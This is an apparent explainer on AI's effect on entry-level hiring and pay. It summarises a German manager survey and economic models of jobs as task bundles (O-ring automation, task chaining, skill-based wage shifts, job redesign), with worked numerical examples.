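In mid-2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, a sector that includes software, media and consulting. Most respondents to this regular survey are chief executives or other senior managers. Rost and Stephany asked each respondent to imagine a lasting need for more staff to do entry-level work, and randomly varied the description of that work. One version described standardised tasks, such as maintaining data and simple research, and the other described tasks that require judgment and independent problem solving, such as preparing individual recommendations.

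Managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 3.2 for standardised tasks and about half a point lower for complex ones. They also rated the importance of having a person check AI's work above 4 for both kinds of task, and slightly higher for complex ones.

Because the job was entry-level in both versions, the difference must come from the tasks, not the worker's lack of experience. This supports the view that AI threatens beginners mainly because firms give them simple work. The experiment does not show how many jobs firms would cut, because respondents faced no consequences for saying they would use AI. It also cannot rule out the productivity explanation. A manager who needs fewer beginners because each now does more has not chosen AI "instead of" a hire, so the question would not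 capture that effect.

Before describing the imaginary job, the survey asked how AI would affect the firm's real hiring over the next two years.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would hire more experienced people. Instead, more German managers expected a decrease than an increase for both experienced workers and beginners, and the gap was larger for beginners. Going by these answers, experienced workers are harder to replace, but AI does not raise overall demand for them. In the US payroll data, by contrast, employment of experienced workers in exposed jobs has kept growing.

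### How to tell the explanations apart

To separate AI from other causes, researchers need to compare how many beginners were hired by firms that, like the agents in the support centre, got access to AI at different times, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. ADP's records don't allow this because the firms are anonymous. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead compared states by how much people there use Claude. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell furthest, by about 19 percent, in the states with the highest use. However, those states may have more of the technology and finance firms that cut hiring for other reasons.

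If the slowdown caused the gap, young people in exposed jobs should catch up once hiring recovers generally. If the gap persists while firms hire beginners for other work, AI becomes a more likely cause. The gap has widened since interest rates peaked, but this is only a partial test because hiring has stayed low.

Even if AI is responsible, researchers cannot tell from employment figures alone whether it made beginners more productive or took over their tasks. They would also need records of what beginners produce and what work firms give them. If AI made beginners more productive, they should handle a growing share of the same work, and firms with more customers should hire more of them. If AI took over their tasks, simple work should disappear from junior jobs, and hiring should fall most where those jobs contained little else. Firms with more customers would then hire few additional beginners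 unless they also gave them harder work, which beginners have traditionally learned to do by starting with simple tasks.

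## Why pay depends on the tasks that remain: models of jobs as bundles

The exposure scores in the payroll and job-posting studies add up a job's tasks as if they were independent. But a worker who no longer does one task has more time for the others, and may be better or worse at them than a colleague. The employer may also reassign some of the remaining tasks. Models from 2025 and 2026 describe each of these effects. Autor and Thompson's model also treats a job as a bundle of tasks, but it mainly concerns how many people qualify for the work that remains.

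### When task qualities multiply

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study work in which one badly done task spoils the whole result. The idea goes back to a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, output is the product of the qualities of all the tasks:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

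A worker has a fixed amount of time and does a task better the more time they spend on it. A machine does a task at a fixed quality θ for a fixed rent and takes none of the worker's time.

Suppose a job has three tasks, the quality of each task equals the time spent on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. A worker with one unit of time does best by dividing it equally, so output is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.037. If a machine of quality 0.5 takes over one task, the worker can spend half the time on each of the other two, and output rises to 0.5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125. The machine's higher quality alone would raise output only to 0.056. The rest of the gain comes from the extra time the worker spends on the other two tasks, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism.

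Because of this mechanism, even a machine that is worse than the worker can raise output. At quality 0.15, less than half the worker's 0.33, output is 0.15 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.0375, slightly more than without the machine. In general, automating k of n tasks raises output if

θ > q × ((n − k)/n)^((n−k)/k)

where q is the quality the worker achieved on each task before. In the example, the threshold is 0.148. A machine that barely passes it adds so little that a firm would use it only if it were almost free.

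The rent also affects how many tasks a firm automates at once. The table shows the same job with machines of quality 0.5 that each cost 0.1.

| Tasks done by machines | Output | Output minus rent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| 3 (no worker) | 0.125 | −0.175 |

A firm that considered one machine at a time would rent none, because the first one costs more than it adds. Renting two together is worthwhile, because the worker can then concentrate on a single task. Firms may therefore automate several tasks at once after a long period without change, even if the machines improve gradually.

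In the example, the worker's output more than triples when machines do one of the job's tasks. An exposure index would give the job a score of one third, which is easily misread as a third less need for the worker. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices that add up tasks overstate displacement when the tasks are complements.

This conclusion is more reliable for the value of each worker's labour than for the number of jobs. If higher output means a better product, such as a more accurate diagnosis, the hospital still needs a doctor for each patient. But if it means more units, and customers buy no more than before, the firm in the example needs only 30 percent of its workers, so the index would understate the job losses.

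### The last task

If a machine takes over the last task too, the worker has nothing left to focus on, so the focus mechanism stops. In the table, the worker does the last task at quality 1, and output halves when the third machine replaces the worker.

Better machines narrow this difference. If machines cost almost nothing, a firm will pay a worker at most what the worker adds over a third machine, which is θ² − θ³. This maximum rises from 0.125 at a machine quality of 0.5 to a peak of 0.148 at two thirds, then falls to 0.081 at 0.9 and to zero at 1. Total output grows throughout. Steady progress in AI could therefore raise a worker's pay for years and then lower it, even if neither the worker nor the kind of progress changes.

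In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans accepts that the remaining tenth can become more valuable, but warns that the effect on pay is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible. The worker may contribute more, but the firm may also have a better alternative to employing them.

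The number of tasks in a job also affects a firm's incentive to automate it. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in the newsletter aleximas, gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. If people still do 19 other tasks in the job, the firm saves some of their time but keeps paying them, whereas if this is the last task, it saves their entire wages. On this reasoning, long-haul truck drivers are at greater risk than management consultants, although consultants are more exposed to AI. Drivers mostly drive, while others load the truck and plan the route. Consultants combine research, data analysis, presentations and dealing with clients, so they still have plenty to do if a tool does the analysis.

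The comparison is plausible, but the number of tasks in a job depends on how finely the work is divided. The essay treats driving as one task, though an engineer could divide it into dozens, such as merging into traffic and reversing up to a loading dock. Drivers are at risk because a single system might take over all of these tasks at once.

The O-ring result depends on the assumption that workers use the freed time to do their other tasks better. To test this, researchers would have to record how people spend their time and how well they do each task, before and after a machine takes over one of the tasks. If people handled more cases at the same quality, or went home earlier, there would be no focus effect. Gans calls for such data. So far the evidence is indirect. The newsletter essay mentions more than 870 approved AI tools for radiology. These have not replaced radiologists, but legal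 responsibility or slow adoption could also explain that. Among the Danish chatbot users whom Humlum and Vestergaard studied, any improvement in other tasks had not led to noticeably higher pay.

### Why neighbouring tasks matter

In the O-ring model, the order of the tasks doesn't matter. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, assume that work follows a sequence of steps and that AI can pass its output directly from one step to the next, forming what they call a chain. A person checks only the last step's result, so a longer chain needs no additional checks, but it is more likely to fail.

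Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. The following figures are invented to illustrate the effect of chaining. Fetching the data by hand takes 10 minutes, while checking data fetched by AI would take 12, so the data scientist fetches it by hand. AI already does the analysis and drafts the report. Each check of the report takes 20 minutes, and the AI succeeds in 80 percent of attempts, so the data scientist spends an average of 20/0.8 = 25 minutes on checks.

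Suppose AI also fetches the data as part of the same request and gets this step right 90 percent of the time. The whole chain succeeds in 72 percent of attempts, and the average time spent on checks rises to 20/0.72, or about 28 minutes. Having AI fetch the data adds 3 minutes of checking and saves 10 minutes of work. AI therefore does the task, even though it would take less of the data scientist's time to do it by hand if the task were considered alone.

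This changes a basic prediction of the task model, in which each task goes to whoever does it at the lowest cost. It also means two jobs with the same exposure score can differ in how much AI takes over. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand background research, examples and slides to AI together, then check the finished slides. A tutor does similar things between exchanges with a student, so each use of AI needs its own request and check.

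Chaining can also reduce the skill a job requires. Before AI, a firm might employ several specialists and lose time whenever one handed work to another. With a reliable chain, it may need only one person to request and check the output, possibly someone with less training. The remaining worker's prospects are better in the O-ring model, which assumes that the remaining task benefits from more of that person's time. The O-ring model fits better than the chaining model if that task is like negotiating with a client, but not if it is like approving a report.

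Demirer and colleagues tested the model with O*NET tasks, Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores and Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. The tasks that people give to AI tend to come one after another in an occupation's workflow. Among occupations with the same share of exposed tasks, AI does fewer of those tasks when they are more scattered through the workflow. And when similar tasks appear in different occupations, AI is more likely to do the task in occupations where it also does the neighbouring ones. This last comparison is the most informative because it helps rule out another explanation, that neighbouring tasks are often alike and AI might simply be good at all of them.

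The main weakness is that the order of the tasks in each occupation came from a GPT model, not from observing people at work. The usage data also do not show whether people checked the output of one task before it went into the next. Logs from companies' AI systems could settle this, and would count against the economic model if they showed people checking every step. The economic model also assumes that checking the final result catches earlier mistakes, but a report based on the wrong data can look sound. If firms learn from experience that final checks miss such mistakes, they will keep chains short.

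### Two colleagues and one machine

Workers in both of these models start out alike. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2026) let workers differ in how good they are at each task, so the same automation can raise one worker's pay and lower a colleague's.

In their model, a worker's pay in an occupation is

log wage = μ + Σ (share of time spent on the task) × (log skill at the task)

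where μ is the same for everyone in the occupation. When a machine takes over a task, its share of time falls to zero and the other shares grow in proportion. In an example from Freund and Mann's slides, a job's tasks take up 20, 40, 10 and 30 percent of the time. If a machine does the first, the others take up 50, 12.5 and 37.5 percent. The change in the mix of tasks then affects a worker's log wage by

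share of time on the automated task × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

Suppose lawyers spend 40 percent of their time on document review, which AI then takes over completely. The table compares two lawyers in the same job. It shows how far each one's skill and pay exceed those of the least skilled lawyer, in log points (roughly percent).

| | Better with documents | Better with clients |
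|---|---|---|
| Skill at document review | 50 | 10 |
| Skill at all other tasks | 20 | 40 |
| Pay before | 32 | 28 |
| Pay after | 20 | 40 |

The lawyer who was slightly better paid now earns much less than the other, though both would have the same exposure score. Automation also changes μ, which rises if the machine makes legal work more productive and falls if legal services become cheaper. A change in μ moves both lawyers' pay by the same percentage, so it cannot undo the reversal.

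This result assumes that everyone in an occupation divides their time the same way, however good they are at each task. Freund and Mann defend the assumption by noting that most economists are probably better at mathematics than at e-mail but still have to answer their e-mail. However, a law firm may already give most of its documents to the lawyer who reviews them best. That lawyer would then lose more than the model predicts, and a colleague who rarely reviews documents would gain little.

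### Inferring skills from pay and job changes

No survey measures how good people are at dozens of different tasks, so Freund and Mann infer people's skills from their pay and choice of job. They give the example of software engineers, who code, and economists, who code and write. If someone has worked in both occupations, their pay as an engineer shows how well they code, and their pay as an economist then shows how well they write. Suppose this person earned $40 an hour as an engineer and $50 an hour as an economist who split their time equally between coding and writing. If μ is the same in both jobs, an hour of their writing is worth $62.50, because the model uses the geometric average and √(40 × 62.5) = 50.

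A person who has only ever been an economist reveals less about their skills, but their choice suggests that they don't code well enough to prefer engineering. Freund and Mann search for the averages, spreads and correlations of skills that make the observed pay and job choices of thousands of people most likely.

They grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 kinds, such as processing records and providing customer service, and used a language model to estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each kind. They compared these estimates with O*NET ratings and a German survey of workers. They took pay and job histories from a US survey that followed 6,033 people from 1979 to 2018.

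The estimated model matches occupations' shares of employment closely (correlation 0.94) but their average pay less well (0.49). Differences between occupations account for 30 percent of the variation in pay in the data, but only 13 percent in the model. Too much of the model's variation is therefore between people in the same occupation, so it may exaggerate how differently AI will affect them. The model also assumes that each person's skills are fixed for life, although people get better at tasks they practise and can retrain when a machine takes over the task they do best.

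The model passes one historical check. When Freund and Mann changed each occupation's task mix from what it was before 2000 to what it was afterwards, the return to social skills rose in the model, as Deming had found, and employment moved from the middle of the pay scale to both ends.

### Moderate and high exposure

Freund and Mann assumed that AI takes over the share of each kind of task that Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully automatable. These are mainly tasks that involve processing information. In the projection, moderate exposure raises pay on average and high exposure lowers it. Their slides show this as a hump-shaped curve but give no percentages for either group.

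The hump arises because people choose occupations that suit them. In a slightly exposed job, AI tends to take over side tasks and leave people with what they do best. In a highly exposed job, it takes over the tasks that attracted them to the occupation. When Freund and Mann hold the mix of tasks fixed, the hump disappears.

Gains and losses vary widely around the averages, and some of the largest go to people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Those who lose often can't avoid the loss by changing jobs, because the other jobs that suit them use the same skills and also pay less than before. People who move into exposed occupations tend to gain. For example, a person who is good with customers but poor at processing records can now take an office job that used to require both skills.

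Across the economy, the return to analytical skills falls, and the returns to social and non-routine manual skills rise. Low earners gain slightly more than high earners, but average pay changes little at any earnings level, ranging from a loss of about 1 percent to a gain of about 3 percent.

An earlier version of the study, from October 2025, seemed more favourable to exposed occupations. In a Minneapolis Fed article about that version, *How much of your job will AI take over?*, McKay (2026) reports that average wages rise in occupations where AI takes over the processing of records. The two results measure different things. An occupation's average wage can rise because people with more suitable skills move in, while many existing workers leave for worse-paid jobs. The earlier version also held the price of each occupation's output fixed, whereas the 2026 version lets it respond to changes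 in output.

To test the model, researchers would need to measure people's skills before their employer adopts AI and then follow their pay. If the model is right, the pay of those who were best at the automated tasks should fall behind that of others in the same occupation. If colleagues' pay moves together regardless of what they were good at, either the model is wrong or employers pay by job title and adjust too slowly for skill differences to matter. Freund and Mann cite work by Eisfeldt and colleagues (2025) as consistent with gains at low exposure and losses at high exposure, but an average pattern does not show that skills caused those changes. The support-centre study compared colleagues of different skill but measured their output, not their pay.

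### When firms redraw the job

In Freund and Mann's model, people can change occupations, but each occupation keeps all the tasks that machines have not taken over. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a radiologist who reads images and advises other doctors, while a separate technical specialist checks the quality of the imaging software. If AI begins to read the images, the hospital could combine advising doctors and supervising the AI in one broad job, or employ a different person for each. The broad job rewards people who are fairly good at both tasks, while the narrow jobs reward people who are excellent at one, so a skill that hardly affected a radiologist's pay before could come to determine it.

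Gans (2026) argued in the May version of *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that studies that regress pay on AI exposure can be misleading if they assume each job still consists of the same tasks. The regression can even get the sign of AI's effect wrong. An invented example with two occupations shows how.

| | Low exposure (0.1) | High exposure (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of automation if the job keeps its shape | −2% | −10% |
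| Effect of splitting the job between specialists | 0 | +15% |
| Change in pay that researchers observe | −2% | +5% |

Automation lowers pay more in the highly exposed occupation, but researchers see pay there rise by 7 points relative to the other occupation. They might conclude that automating tasks raises pay, when the whole gain comes from letting people specialise. If employers had instead combined the remaining tasks into broader jobs, researchers could have made the opposite error. Gans finds that the bias has no general direction, so researchers cannot correct for it without measuring how jobs changed.

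If AI caused the employer to split the job, the positive estimate of 7 points correctly measures the combined effect of AI and the new arrangement. But it is wrong as a forecast for employers that use the same AI and organise the work differently.

The current abstract of Gans's paper no longer mentions the wrong sign. It describes a model in which tasks differ in the expertise they require and a job's wage depends on the most expert one, much as in Autor and Thompson's work. Giving simple tasks to an expert wastes expensive time, but giving them to someone else forces that person to work out what the expert already knew. Firms draw the boundaries of jobs where these two costs balance.

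Automation can split a job up or broaden it. If a machine has standard inputs and outputs that anyone can handle, the firm can divide the job around it. If operating the machine requires knowledge of the particular case, the job grows to include more tasks. In a law firm, for example, the partner who knows which issues will decide a lawsuit may be the best person to direct a document search. The partner then takes over the search with AI's help, and the firm no longer needs the junior who used to do it. This could produce the gap between beginners and experienced staff in the US payroll data, even if AI did none of the partner's original tasks.

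AI could also change jobs without automating anything, by making it easier for workers to pass on what they know. For example, a good summary of a patient's history lets a second doctor take over with less effort. The model also implies that small changes in technology can change the content of jobs considerably while saving firms very little, so large changes in job descriptions don't necessarily mean large gains in productivity.

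All of this assumes that employers can redraw jobs fairly freely. Garicano, Li and Wu's *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* centres its model on the cost of separating tasks, because employers pay for whole jobs and AI's effect depends on that cost. Licensing rules are one barrier, since a hospital cannot give a radiologist's legal duties to a technician just because it would be cheaper.

Wang and colleagues found rewritten jobs in US postings, and Feimi and colleagues found narrower jobs in Europe. Both results suggest that employers are redrawing jobs, but neither shows what happened to the pay of the people who held the old ones. A direct test would follow the staff of hospitals that bought the same image-reading system, where some hospitals created a broad role and others split the work. If pay changed in the same way at both kinds of hospital, redrawing the job would matter much less than Gans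 supposes.
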